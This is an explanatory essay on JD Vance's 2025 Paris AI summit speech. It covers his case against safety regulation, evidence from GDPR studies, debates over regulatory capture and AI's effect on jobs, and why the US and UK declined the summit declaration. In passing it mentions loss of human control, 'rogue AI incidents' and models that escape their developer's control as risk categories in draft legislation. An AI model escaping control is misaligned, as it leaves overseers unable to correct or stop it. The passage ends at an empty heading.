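# JD Vance's 2025 Paris speech on AI opportunity and safety regulation

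## What did Vance say in Paris, and to whom?

On 11 February 2025, three weeks after becoming US Vice President, JD Vance spoke for fifteen and a half minutes at the AI Action Summit, an international meeting on artificial intelligence at the Grand Palais in Paris. The speech is best known for one sentence from the middle: "The AI future is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety" (Vance, 2025, *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris*). Governments had begun the summit series to discuss AI safety, the usual name for work and rules meant to prevent serious harm from AI systems, including misuse, accidents and loss of human control.

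The speech was Vance's first foreign address, according to *France's AI Action Summit*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS. The Los Angeles Times (2025), in *JD Vance rails against ‘excessive’ AI regulation in rebuke to Europe*, described the audience as global leaders and tech industry executives. A photograph in the Dayton Daily News' *JD Vance rails against 'excessive regulation' of AI at Paris summit* (2025) shows Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, listening next to the musician Pharrell Williams. Vance took the stage at 10:50, after the summit's co-hosts, French president Emmanuel Macron and Indian prime minister Narendra Modi. Sanger (2025), in *Vice Presidential Pool Reports of February 11, 2025*, called the speech "sharply-worded" and interpreted it as a caution to the Europeans in particular. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, spoke next,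 and Vance did not stay to listen. When the two met that afternoon, she praised the "optimism" in his speech and did not raise their disagreement while reporters were in the room.

### Two summits on safety, then one on action

In November 2023 the British government invited about 100 people to Bletchley Park for the first AI Safety Summit. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union agreed on the UK government's *Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). They said that frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, had the potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm". They were particularly concerned about cybersecurity and biotechnology, and about unintended loss of control as well as deliberate misuse. They also recognised the importance of a "pro-innovation and proportionate" approach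 to regulation, so the first text in the summit series did not treat safety and growth as opposing goals.

Six months later, in Seoul, the leaders of ten countries and the EU put innovation and inclusivity next to safety as "inter-related goals" in the UK government's *Seoul Declaration for safe, innovative and inclusive AI* (2024). The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) sets out separate commitments by sixteen companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and China's Zhipu.ai. They promised to say before the Paris summit which risks they regarded as intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model whose risks they could not keep below that threshold. Many of the companies met the commitment, CSIS reports, but none presented its framework at the summit, and they used the stage to show new products instead.

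By July 2024, France had already "deprioritized" the risks of frontier models in planning the summit, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2024), an American foreign-policy institute. It also dropped the word "safety" from the title. Anne Bouverot, France's special envoy on AI, explained in an interview quoted in Neuillé's *From Safety To Action* (2025) that talk of safety tends to dwell on risks and so keeps people from "being on the front foot". The French Foreign Ministry's *AI Action Summit* (2025) lists five themes: public service AI, the future of work, innovation and culture, trust in AI, and global governance. The safety discussions of the first two summits now came under "trust". More than 1,000 people from over 100 countries attended.

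The evening before Vance spoke, Macron announced €109 billion of investment in France, promised to go "faster and faster" and said that Europe would simplify its regulations (*Déclaration de M. Emmanuel Macron, président de la République, sur l'intelligence artificielle*, 2025). Vance opened by declining to talk about safety, a subject his hosts had already made a lower priority.

US policy on AI had also changed. On 23 January 2025, nineteen days before the speech, President Donald Trump signed an order making it national policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" (Federal Register, 2025). He gave officials 180 days to write an action plan for achieving this. He also told them to review all agency actions taken under President Joe Biden's 2023 order on safe and trustworthy AI, which Trump had revoked, and to suspend, revise or rescind any that obstructed the new policy.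 The plan had not been written when Vance went to Paris, so he could describe only its aim.

### The speech in order

Vance began with a joke about having come for the "free wine" and then set the subject. AI safety had been the title of the conference a couple of years before; "I'm here to talk about AI opportunity". Conferences on a new technology, in his view, tend to be too self-conscious and too averse to risk, and AI called for the opposite. To restrict its development now would unfairly benefit incumbents, companies that already hold a strong position in the market, and would paralyse one of the most promising technologies in generations. He then announced four points:

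1. American AI will remain "the gold standard" worldwide, and the United States will be the partner of choice for foreign countries and businesses.
2. "Excessive regulation" could kill the industry "just as it's taking off", so the administration will encourage pro-growth policies.
3. AI must remain "free from ideological bias", and nobody will turn American AI into a tool for "authoritarian censorship".
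4. The administration will keep AI on a "pro-worker growth path", so that it creates jobs in the United States.

Vance gives the four unequal time, spending more than a third of the speech on regulation and a passage on energy that develops from it.

On the first point, Vance claimed that the United States has every layer of the AI stack: the design of advanced chips, the algorithms and the applications built on them. To protect that lead, he pledged that the most powerful systems would be "built in the US with American designed and manufactured chips". He also denied wanting to go it alone. He said America wished to be a partner to everyone in the room, but that this kind of trust needed international rules that foster AI and do not strangle it. He asked the Europeans to meet the new frontier with optimism "rather than trepidation", as The Journal prints the line (the transcript has "intrepidation").

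Vance based his case for light regulation on the American record, arguing that an open regulatory environment had encouraged companies to experiment and invest. He expected more than half of the roughly $700 billion that the world would spend on AI in 2028 to go to the United States, but gave no source for the figure. He said that the coming action plan would avoid an "overly precautionary regulatory regime" and that American law would keep "big tech, little tech, and all other developers" on equal terms. He said other countries could follow this model "if it makes sense for your nations".

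Vance followed this invitation with a warning. He said the administration had heard that some foreign governments were thinking of "tightening the screws" on American technology companies, and that "America cannot and will not accept that".

Vance cited two European laws as examples, neither of them about AI. The Digital Services Act governs how online platforms must handle illegal content and other risks. Vance objected to its rules on taking down content and "policing so-called misinformation". He said that stopping a predator who preys on a child online is very different from stopping a grown man or woman from reading an opinion that a government considers misinformation. His complaint about the GDPR, the EU's law on personal data, was that small firms must either pay "endless legal compliance costs" or risk huge fines, and that some have blocked European users instead. Because the first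 objection concerns speech and the second concerns competition, a government could accept either one and reject the other.

Vance then turned from regulation to energy. The AI industry was "hungry for reliable power and high-quality semiconductors", he said, yet too many of America's friends were deindustrialising and driving reliable power off their grids. His famous line that hand-wringing about safety would not win the AI future came next. Quotations often omit the second half, which says the future will be won by building, "from reliable power plants to the manufacturing facilities" that make chips. Vance said AI excited him because it was grounded in the physical economy. Silicon Valley had spent twenty years in "the world of bits", he said, whereas AI would depend on and transform "the world of atoms".

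In context, the sentence is a claim about what makes a country succeed in AI, and Vance used it to criticize energy policy as much as safety policy. He did not argue there that the risks are small or imaginary. But even in context, the line counts against safety regulation. About a minute later he compared AI to the steam engine and Bessemer steel and said that the new industrial revolution would never come to pass if "overregulation deters innovators from taking the risks necessary". His rebuke about power also did not fit his host, Macron, very well. Macron had boasted the evening before that nuclear plants produce more than 75 per cent of French electricity, and had answered Trump's slogan "drill, baby, drill" with "plug, baby, plug".

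Vance then warned that AI would also fail to deliver if "massive players" came to dominate it and used it to censor users or control their thoughts. He told the leaders that the people pressing them hardest for aggressive regulation very often had "an incumbent advantage in the market". He said that when such a company asks for safety regulation, governments should ask whether the rule would benefit the public or the company. He did not name a company or a proposal.

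Vance next said that governments, businesses and nonprofit organisations had pushed "downright ahistorical social agendas" through AI. He cited image generators that had shown George Washington as black and American soldiers of the First World War as women. People laughed at this, he said, but should remember the lesson. He said the administration would keep ideological bias out of American-made AI and would not let these systems limit what citizens may say, because people can be trusted to debate in an "open marketplace of ideas".

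This argument and the complaint about the Digital Services Act rest on the same idea, that adults should judge information for themselves and that whoever filters it for them holds a power that is easy to abuse. The idea is straightforward to apply to a government that orders platforms to police misinformation, but harder to apply to one that undertakes to keep private companies' models unbiased. Someone then has to decide what counts as bias, which is also a power over what people read. Vance did not say who would decide or how. The January order, as published in the Federal Register, calls for systems "free from ideological bias or engineered social agendas" but defines neither term.

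Vance then turned from censorship to foreign adversaries. He said authoritarian regimes had stolen AI and used it for military intelligence, surveillance, propaganda and the capture of foreign data, and that the administration would "block such efforts, full stop". It would protect American AI and chips from theft and misuse, and work with allies to close adversaries' routes to dangerous capabilities. He warned the other delegations against buying cheap, subsidised technology from such regimes, such as security cameras and 5G equipment. Partnering with them, he said, "means chaining your nation to an authoritarian master" that wants to seize its information infrastructure. He did not name the country he had in mind, but Sanger and CSIS both read the passage as several warnings to China. This is the only part of the speech in which Vance wanted more government control over AI. He treated hostile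 states' use of the technology as a present danger and promised restrictions in response, though he did not describe any of this as safety.

The fourth point, on workers, mixes a forecast with a promise. Vance had said near the start that AI "will never replace human beings" and that leaders of the AI industry who talk about replacing workers miss the point. He now added that almost all of the most immediate uses of AI, from law and medicine to manufacturing, supplement people's work. He expected higher wages and better benefits to follow, and thought that a workforce skilled in AI and a "worker first" immigration policy would together bring back jobs that businesses had moved abroad. He promised that schools would teach students to manage and supervise AI tools, and that workers would have "a seat at the table" in all major federal policy decisions. He gave few other details and did not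 say what the government would do if the forecast turned out wrong.

Vance closed by describing how, the day before, he had held the sword of the Marquis de Lafayette, the French officer who fought for American independence. London Business School's *Deconstructing JD Vance speech on AI* places this at Les Invalides, the military museum in Paris. Vance said such weapons are "dangerous in the wrong hands" but "incredible tools for liberty and prosperity" in the right ones. He argued that if nations took the wrong approach to other things that people might think dangerous, "things like AI", and held themselves back, they would alter the future of the project that Lafayette and the American founders began.

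In comparing AI to a sabre, Vance concedes that it can be dangerous, but he attributes all of the danger to the person holding it. That fits his passage on authoritarian regimes, where the answer is to keep the technology away from the wrong people. But because a sabre does nothing unless someone picks it up, the comparison doesn't cover the other worry in the Bletchley Declaration, that a system might do harm nobody intended.

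Right after the story, Vance added a qualification that short accounts tend to omit. None of this meant that "all concerns about safety go out the window", he said, "but focus matters", and the focus now had to be on opportunity.

### What the speech rejects and what it leaves open

The word "safety" occurs five times in the transcript. Vance used it once to name the subject he had not come to discuss, once in his remark about hand-wringing, twice about incumbents who ask for regulation, and once in the closing qualification. He did not define it or describe any specific catastrophic risk, such as AI-assisted biological weapons or cyberattacks, or systems that escape human control. Sanger wrote that day that Vance had spent no time on "guardrails" against abuse.

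He did not mention the EU AI Act either. This 2024 law regulates AI systems according to risk, and its first provisions had taken effect on 2 February, nine days before the speech. Listeners could reasonably assume that his remarks about excessive regulation covered it, but the European laws he actually attacked were the Digital Services Act and the GDPR. He also did not mention the Paris declaration, the summit's non-binding statement, which the United States declined to sign.

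Vance rejected outright a policy that puts precaution first. He opposed restricting AI development "now" and an "overly precautionary" regime at home, and said the United States would not accept foreign governments tightening their rules on American technology companies. He also rejected the idea that safety should be the main subject of a meeting like the one in Paris.

Vance accepted some regulation. He asked for international regulatory regimes of a certain kind, spoke of American laws that keep competition fair, and agreed that governments should protect children online. His argument depends mostly on the words "excessive" and "overly", but he gave no test for either, so it is unclear from the speech whether he would object to a narrow duty to test frontier models before release. He told governments to ask who benefits from safety rules that large companies favour, which does not rule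 out every such rule. He said that some safety concerns remain, but not which ones or who in the administration would deal with them.

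## Would safety rules stifle AI and protect its largest companies?

Vance gave little evidence in Paris for his claims that early regulation could kill the AI industry, that incumbents ask for safety rules to protect themselves, and that AI will never replace human beings. Economists had already studied the effects of the GDPR, one of the laws he attacked. By the end of 2026, there was also a record of what AI companies ask legislators for, and some early data on jobs.

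### Could early regulation kill the industry?

Vance stated the conclusion of this argument but left most of its premises unstated. The first premise is that nobody can tell in advance which uses of a new technology will succeed, so progress depends on many firms trying many things. The second is that each rule adds cost or delay to every attempt. The third is that rules written early will often miss the real dangers, because nobody yet knows what those are. If all of this is true, early rules stop many good products and prevent little harm.

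Supporters also cited competition with China. *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda*, published by the free-market R Street Institute on the day of the speech, praised Vance for choosing "permissionless innovation", the principle that developers may launch products without prior approval, over Europe's precautionary approach. It argued that if layers of regulation weaken Western technology companies, autocratic governments will fill the gap, and free speech and privacy will suffer along with growth. It blamed Europe's poor record in digital technology on such regulation, which now includes the EU AI Act. But it offered no figures, and Europe also has less venture capital and a more fragmented market than the United States, so the comparison cannot show how much of Europe's lag comes from regulation.

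The US Chamber of Commerce, the country's largest business lobby, took a milder position. Its technology policy director, Richards (2025), welcomed the warning about excessive regulation but asked for "a risk-based approach" that relies mainly on existing laws. He worried more about American states than about Europe. He wrote that Colorado, Texas, California and Virginia were considering EU-style bills, and that Congress should set a single national strategy instead. A government could agree with him and still require safety tests for a few frontier models.

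The best evidence for Vance's side comes from research on the GDPR, which took effect in May 2018. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) tracked 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store every quarter from July 2016 to October 2019. The number of available apps in its data reached 2.8 million in late 2017, then fell about 32 per cent by the end of 2018. The rate at which new apps entered the store fell by 47.2 per cent. Entry to Apple's store also roughly halved, so a change in Google's own policies is unlikely to have caused the drop.

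Janßen and colleagues argue that the GDPR made fewer apps worth launching because it raised developers' costs and reduced their expected revenue. Developers had to pay for legal advice and data protection officers, and the law restricted targeted advertising. The number of new apps that reached 10,000 or 100,000 installations fell nearly as much as entry overall, which suggests that developers could not foresee which apps would fail and that the law kept out successful apps too. Janßen and colleagues estimated that in the long run the law would reduce consumer surplus, the value that users get beyond what they pay, by 32 per cent, and total app use by 30.6 per cent. Of the 650 German developers they surveyed, one in seven had withdrawn an app because of the new requirements, and one in eleven had decided not to launch an app they had already developed.

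These large effects directly support Vance's premise about unpredictability, but the study has limits. The apps that left the store had few users, so most of the estimated loss comes from apps that never launched. The GDPR covers any firm that handles EU residents' data, wherever it is based, so the researchers could find hardly any unaffected apps for comparison. Other changes around 2018 may therefore explain part of the fall. The estimate also leaves out privacy benefits that users do not notice. Apps became less intrusive after the law, although that trend had begun earlier.

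Other economists studied whether the GDPR helped the largest firms. Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2023), in *Privacy and Market Concentration*, examined more than 27,000 leading websites and the outside technology vendors they use. In the week after the law took effect, the sites' use of vendors fell by 15 per cent for EU users. Sites were more likely to keep the biggest vendors, so concentration in the vendor market rose by 17 per cent, which mainly benefited Facebook and Google. *European Privacy Law and Global Markets for Data*, which follows more than 110,000 websites for 18 months, also reports that most vendors lost market share while Google gained it. But Johnson and colleagues found that the overall rise in concentration had faded by the end of 2018, persisting only among advertising vendors, the group that regulators watched most closely.

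How far these results apply to AI depends on whom a rule covers. The GDPR applies even to someone with one small app. A law with duties for everyone who sells or uses AI in hiring or lending would be similarly broad, as are the EU AI Act's rules for high-risk uses. A duty to test frontier models before release falls on a handful of companies, and firms that build products on those models would be affected only through later releases or higher prices. So the GDPR studies are a serious argument against broad rules but a weak one against narrow rules. R Street's point about China is more relevant to narrow rules, because the companies that would have to wait for test results are the ones that compete with Chinese developers.

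Critics of the speech reply that a lack of rules can also slow an industry, because accidents frighten customers and voters. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, compares frontier AI to aircraft, cars and drugs, which are essential to a modern economy but can kill many people if badly made. People buy plane tickets partly because someone other than the airline has certified the plane. Amodei also thinks public hostility to data centres is largely an outlet for wider economic anxiety about AI. If he is right, distrust is already an obstacle to the building that Vance wanted. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, wrote that stronger state laws were imminent after a summer of "rogue AI incidents". An industry that avoids rules early may get stricter ones after an accident.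 However, none of this provides a figure to compare with the 47 per cent fall in app entry, and the critics' reply remains a plausible analogy.

The two sides agree on more than the speech suggests. Amodei accepts that regulators often lack the information to make good decisions, and that a law written in 2023 or 2024 could easily have imposed "pointless or low-value compliance requirements" while missing the real risks. For that reason Anthropic at first supported only transparency laws. By June 2026 Amodei believed the risks had become clear enough for binding tests, citing the ability of Anthropic's Mythos model to find ways to attack computer systems. Vance's argument for waiting gets weaker as the dangers become easier to identify, and he did not say in Paris what would show that the wait should end.

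### Do incumbents want safety rules for their own benefit?

Vance's second argument can be set out in three steps:

1. The people who press hardest for safety regulation very often work for incumbents.
2. Companies ask for rules that benefit them.
3. Safety regulation will therefore tend to protect incumbents, and governments should be suspicious when they ask for it.

Economists call this danger regulatory capture, in which the regulated industry, or its largest firms, shapes the rules for its own benefit. The GDPR studies show that a law can help large firms unintentionally, and a company that expects this has a reason to support it. When Amodei called for mandatory tests in June 2026, Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that critics would accuse Anthropic of trying to "lock in its own dominance".

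The first step of the argument leaves out many people who ask for rules. In 2024 the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio supported SB 1047, a California safety bill, while OpenAI and Meta wrote letters against it. Advocacy groups such as Encode, which sell no AI models, have also pressed for strict laws. Some supporters of regulation share Vance's suspicion of the companies. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, described a race between "unencumbered" technology companies as a recipe for the worst possible outcomes, but argued that Amodei, whose company was winning that race, should not set its pace.

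The conclusion also confuses the motive for a rule with its merit. A company may ask for a good rule for selfish reasons, or for a bad one out of sincere concern. Its motive is a good reason to read the proposal carefully, but only the proposal's content shows who would pay and what harm it would prevent.

California's SB 53, a transparency law in force since January 2026, spares smaller developers by applying only to those that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Nvidia's H100, a common chip for such work, performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second at its peak and perhaps 40 per cent of that in practice. One training run at the threshold would therefore take about 70 million chip-hours, which at $2 an hour comes to roughly $140 million. A start-up that cannot spend that much has no obligations under the law. Developers above the threshold must publish basic information about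 each new frontier model and report critical safety incidents. Only those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a detailed safety framework and summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk. The EU AI Act uses a similar threshold. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's figure.

The direct cost of SB 53 thus falls on the largest developers, the reverse of what Vance feared. His argument still partly applies to the companies above the threshold. If compliance cost $10 million a year, it would take 2 per cent of revenue from a company that earns $500 million but 0.1 per cent from one that earns $10 billion. The rule would then favour the largest companies over their nearest challengers, even though it spares start-ups. As training gets cheaper, a fixed threshold will also cover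 more firms every year unless legislators raise it.

### "Trojan horse" and "Frankenstein"

Vance returned to the subject in September 2026, after Amodei had called for slower AI development and the heads of several rival companies had agreed. He told reporters that it felt "a little bit weird" to have so many frontier companies "begging the government to regulate them", and that it looked like "a bit of a Trojan horse". According to IANS's *Vance questions AI firms’ push for regulation* (2026), he named no company and did not explain what he thought the companies hoped to gain. He also said that AI carried obvious risks, that the administration wanted to "regulate smartly" and stay ahead of China, and that Congress and the White House should agree on any rules.

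On the *All-In Podcast* the same week, Vance made a different complaint. He described the companies as saying that they have built Frankenstein and that the solution is a world government for AI. He replied, "If you're building Frankenstein, stop." Otherwise, he said, they should build defences and share them with firms "desperate" for protection against the hacking abilities of Anthropic's newest models. He also said that everyone he knew described Amodei as earnest, and that Amodei's position was "not about regulatory capture" (Times of Oman's *Don’t build 'Frankenstein' and then ask for government regulation* (2026)). Here Vance is accusing the companies of avoiding responsibility for what they make, and that accusation doesn't depend on their having a hidden motive.

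Vance has a point about the companies' sincerity. The obvious reply is that a company that stops alone falls behind its competitors, and that only a common rule solves this, but a company can slow down a little without waiting for a law. TechRadar's *AI companies are 'begging the government to regulate them' says JD Vance* pointed out that, as of mid-September, nobody had said which model would arrive later because of the new caution. Anthropic has since partly answered that objection. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Amodei revealed a training delay on 30 November. *AI: Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027* (Parekh, 2026) reports that he also proposed a legal "speed limit" on AI systems that build their successors, and that Anthropic already applies a 14-day version to itself.

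A better test of the Trojan horse theory came in October, when Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Under the draft, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that escapes its developer's control (Stanciuc 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court to block a model, and no other agency could suspend one. Outside evaluators would check companies' models, and the companies could pay them as long as the fee did not depend on the result.

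Safety advocates thought Anthropic's draft was far too weak and compared it with the FRONTIER Act, a bill that a Republican and a Democrat had introduced in the House of Representatives in July. The draft doesn't license evaluators or set standards for them, and they could certify themselves. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, predicted that evaluators would compete to offer the least demanding audit at the lowest price. A court deciding whether to block a model would have to weigh the harm that blocking it might do to the developer, its users and the public, but Encode's Nathan Calvin noted that the draft wouldn't require the court to consider the harm of leaving the model on the market. The draft would also override state laws on frontier AI, including SB 53. The FRONTIER Act would do much the same, but Hashim points out that Anthropic's version would also stop state legislatures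 and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. He considers the draft better than the FRONTIER Act on company security and on models that escape control.

Anthropic defended the draft as an early attempt to turn its published ideas into legislation. Its head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, said that the bill did not include everything the company wanted in law (Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*). He also called the wording on state laws "not precise enough" and promised to revise it. But the draft was weaker than Anthropic's public proposals in at least one respect. In June Amodei had said that the government should authorise and inspect any private organisations that evaluated models.

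The episode supports Vance's advice to ask who benefits from a company's proposal. Anthropic's draft would have served the company by limiting what governments could do, protecting it from state laws and from sudden action by federal officials. But this does not fit Vance's view that companies want heavy regulation that small rivals cannot afford. The people who objected loudest wanted stricter rules and had no market share to defend. On state laws, Anthropic's draft also resembles the single national approach that the Chamber of Commerce asked for when it praised Vance's speech. Someone who applied his test here would have reason to license the evaluators and leave the states more power, which is more regulation than Anthropic proposed.

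Amodei's essay of 30 November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), moved in that direction. It proposed a law with five parts: risk assessments, testing and audits, evaluators embedded in the companies, the speed limit, and measures to pace frontier development. Parekh reports that Amodei now wanted federal rules to be a minimum that states could exceed. Regulatory capture also requires cooperative legislators, and Anthropic has so far found few. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) described the reception of his proposals outside Anthropic as chilly.

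### Will AI never replace human beings?

Vance based his forecast for workers on the most immediate uses of AI, but the word "never" extends it to all later uses. Richards repeated the forecast and added, without giving figures, that AI was already helping small companies to hire. The forecast could mean that AI cannot do a person's work, that employers will not dismiss people because of it, or that total employment will not fall, and the evidence from late 2026 is different for each.

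The best measure of whether AI can do the work is the one in *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika and colleagues, 2025). It gave AI agents freelance projects that clients had paid for, and counted how often evaluators judged the result at least as good as the human professional's. In October 2025 the best agent succeeded on 2.5 per cent of projects. In November 2026 Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 reached 41.3 per cent, according to the company's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Freelance projects are easier to hand over than most jobs, because someone has already separated them from the rest of a business and written down what the client wants. Even so, an AI system that delivers the finished project does more than supplement the freelancer.

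Layoffs attributed to AI are still modest. Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 between May 2023 and October 2026, as Fortune reported in *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026). That is about 5,000 a month, in a country where employers normally lay off well over a million people a month. The count is rough, because companies may blame AI for cuts they would have made anyway, or may stop hiring, which a count of layoffs does not measure. Goldman does see AI weighing on jobs in marketing, graphic design, customer service and parts of technology. It also estimates that construction employment linked to data centres is 319,000 jobs above trend, which fits Vance's prediction that AI would bring work in "the world of atoms". These new jobs do not cancel out the layoffs, since a graphic designer cannot easily become an electrician.

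Total employment has not collapsed. US unemployment was 4.0 per cent in November 2026, according to HRD America's *November jobs report shows surprise loss of 6,000 U.S. jobs* (2026), the same as in January 2025, the month before the speech. But hiring had stalled, and payrolls shrank slightly. A stable unemployment rate can hide problems in particular occupations or among people looking for their first job, and it does not measure whether wages rose as Vance expected.

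Vance's forecast has so far held up for the economy as a whole, but the jump from 2.5 to 41.3 per cent in about a year makes "never" very hard to defend. Amodei, one of the industry leaders who warn about lost jobs, sees a "decent possibility" of significant and lasting losses, because AI may substitute for human thinking more generally than earlier machines did. He proposes wage insurance for people forced into lower-paid work, tax incentives for employers who avoid layoffs, and long-term income support if the demand for labour falls permanently. Vance promised training and a voice for workers in policy, which would help people whose jobs change but would not replace the income of those who lose their jobs.

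## Why did the United States and Britain not sign the declaration?

On the day Vance spoke, dozens of governments at the summit signed a joint declaration, but the United States and Britain did not. Many accounts conflate the speech, the declaration and the two refusals. For example, the headline of Semafor's *US, UK refuse to sign AI safety declaration at international summit* (2025) is misleading because very little of the declaration concerns safety. It is harder to determine whether Britain simply copied the American decision, as other accounts assume.

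### What the signatories agreed to

The Paris declaration, or in full the AI Action Summit's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), lists six priorities:

1. Wider access to AI, to reduce digital divides.
2. AI that is "open, inclusive, transparent, ethical, safe, secure and trustworthy".
3. Good conditions for innovation, without market concentration.
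4. Good effects on work and labour markets.
5. AI that is "sustainable for people and the planet".
6. International cooperation, to coordinate governance.

The practical steps are modest. Nine countries, including France, India, Germany and Kenya, launched a platform and incubator to help public-interest AI projects with data, computing power, money and training. The signatories also welcomed an observatory on AI's energy use with the International Energy Agency, and backed a network of observatories to study AI's effects on jobs.

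The declaration covers safety in one paragraph of three sentences. The signatories praised the Bletchley and Seoul summits, noted the voluntary commitments that companies and governments had made there, and promised to keep addressing AI's risks "to information integrity" and to continue work on transparency. They did not mention biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control or the testing of frontier models. A footnote limits the whole declaration to civil uses of AI, as at earlier summits.

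The declaration is not binding. EU member states had approved it on 6 February as an "NBI", or non-binding instrument, according to the Council of the European Union's *End of Written Procedure* (2025). A government could have signed it without changing any laws, so it was not an example of the "excessive regulation" that Vance attacked.

The declaration was largely written before Vance spoke, not in reply to him. The Council of the European Union's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), a copy that EU officials circulated on 7 February, is nearly identical to the version that governments signed four days later. The main change weakened the text, because the participants said in the draft that they had "worked towards a mapping" of existing AI governance, but in the final version they only took note of discussions in international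 forums.

### Who signed

Sixty-one countries signed the declaration, along with the European Union and the African Union Commission, making 63 signatories by the organisation Climate Action's count. The countries included China, India, Japan, Canada and Australia.

Press figures for the number of signatories differ because the list grew and because reporters counted different things. The French presidency's first list had 58 entries, but Estonia appeared twice. The copy published by the Prime Minister of Canada (2025) removes the duplicate and adds Cambodia, for a total of 58 states, the figure in The Brussels Times' *Paris Summit* (2025). The EU and the African Union Commission bring the total to 60, which some outlets reported as 60 countries. French officials said on the day that more countries might join, according to Business Recorder's *US, Britain have not signed Paris AI summit declaration*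 (2025).

The first list also had fifteen entries that were not countries, including the United Nations, the AI company Hugging Face and the Washington campaign group Center for Democracy and Technology. So some American organisations signed a declaration that their government refused to sign.

### The American refusal

The US government gave no immediate reason. CSIS says the US reportedly objected to too much emphasis on multilateralism (cooperation through international bodies) and to the references to inclusivity, diversity and the environment. This account is second-hand, but it fits the declaration's text. The signatories cited UN resolutions and a UNESCO recommendation on ethics, called for reflection on gender equality and linguistic diversity, and reaffirmed a commitment to start a UN "Global Dialogue on AI governance" and an international scientific panel.

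American officials later made much the same objections in public. Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, told the UN Security Council that existential risk was an "ideological fixation", along with social equity and climate "catastrophism", according to CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals About Global Power*.

Hallam (2025), in *US, UK decline to sign Paris AI summit declaration*, instead explained the American decision by quoting Vance's speech. This explanation is weaker because Vance never mentioned the declaration, and the two European laws he attacked are not in it. He and the signatories also agreed on some subjects. The University of Oxford's *Expert Comment* points out that his "pro-worker growth path" resembles their priority on jobs, and their wish to avoid market concentration is close to his warning about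 "massive players". They conflict most clearly over information integrity, since Vance complained about rules on misinformation, but information integrity is not among the reported objections.

### Did Britain follow Washington?

Britain explained its refusal within hours. A government spokesperson said the declaration "didn't provide enough practical clarity on global governance" and did not sufficiently address "harder questions around national security", according to the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*. The prime minister's office denied any link to the American refusal, saying, "This isn't about the US, this is about our own national interest". LBC's *UK did not sign AI communique over ‘opportunity and security’ concerns* (2025) reports that the government thought the text did not reflect British policy on "opportunity and security".

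Ministers kept to this explanation for months and were vague about the details. The minister responsible for AI said on the day that there were "areas within the agreement that we didn't quite agree with" (Figueiredo and Hersey, *UK just ‘didn't agree' with parts of AI summit declaration, minister says*, 2025). In March Feryal Clark, a technology minister, told Parliament that Britain had worked hard to agree a text that balanced opportunity with security, but had failed on some parts (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). In April Baroness Kramer, an opposition peer, asked which words the government had wanted to remove. Lord Vallance, the minister answering, offered to write to her with "the precise details" (Parallel Parliament, *All 1 Debates between Lord Vallance of Balham and Baroness Kramer*, 2025). When another peer asked in July why Britain had not signed, Twycross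 (2025), also a minister, replied in writing, repeating the February explanation almost word for word and identifying no passage.

The complaint about national security is reasonable, though limited. The footnote on civil uses does not resolve it, because criminals and terrorists can also use civilian AI systems for cyberattacks or to make weapons, and the signatories wrote nothing about either. The complaint about governance is harder to interpret. Britain may have wanted firmer international arrangements, or it may not have wanted to support arrangements nobody had defined.

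Several people suspected that Britain also wanted to please Washington. Faisal Lalani, a researcher at the Global Center on AI Governance, said in New America's *An Inside Look into the Paris AI Summit* (2025) that Britain had "followed suit", probably because it feared losing American engagement with its AI institutes. Jeni Tennison, who runs the non-profit Connected by Data, told Computer Weekly it was unclear whether the government objected to anything in particular or was "simply trying to stay on the good side of Trump and US investors". The timing made this plausible, because Trump had just decided on tariffs for imported steel and aluminium, and Britain was trying to keep good relations with him. UKAI, a British trade body that supported the refusal, welcomed the chance to keep working closely with "our US partners". All this suggests why Britain might have wanted to please Washington,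 but none of these people claimed to know how ministers made the decision.

The rest of Britain's conduct fits the theory less well. At the same summit it signed separate agreements on cybersecurity, on AI's effects on the workforce and on sustainability, a subject to which the Americans reportedly objected. In July Twycross wrote that the government still planned to introduce an AI law, and that the law must fit "a broader global approach to AI security". Vance had asked other governments for nearly the opposite. Britain's stated reasons also differ from the reported American ones, since Britain said it wanted the declaration to do more on governance and security.

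Days after the summit, the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The new name fits the government's explanation for not signing, which emphasized national security. It also drops "safety", a word the US administration disliked, so people who already think Britain was following Washington can count it as further evidence. The name alone does not show which risks the institute stopped or started studying.

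### Opposite complaints about the same text

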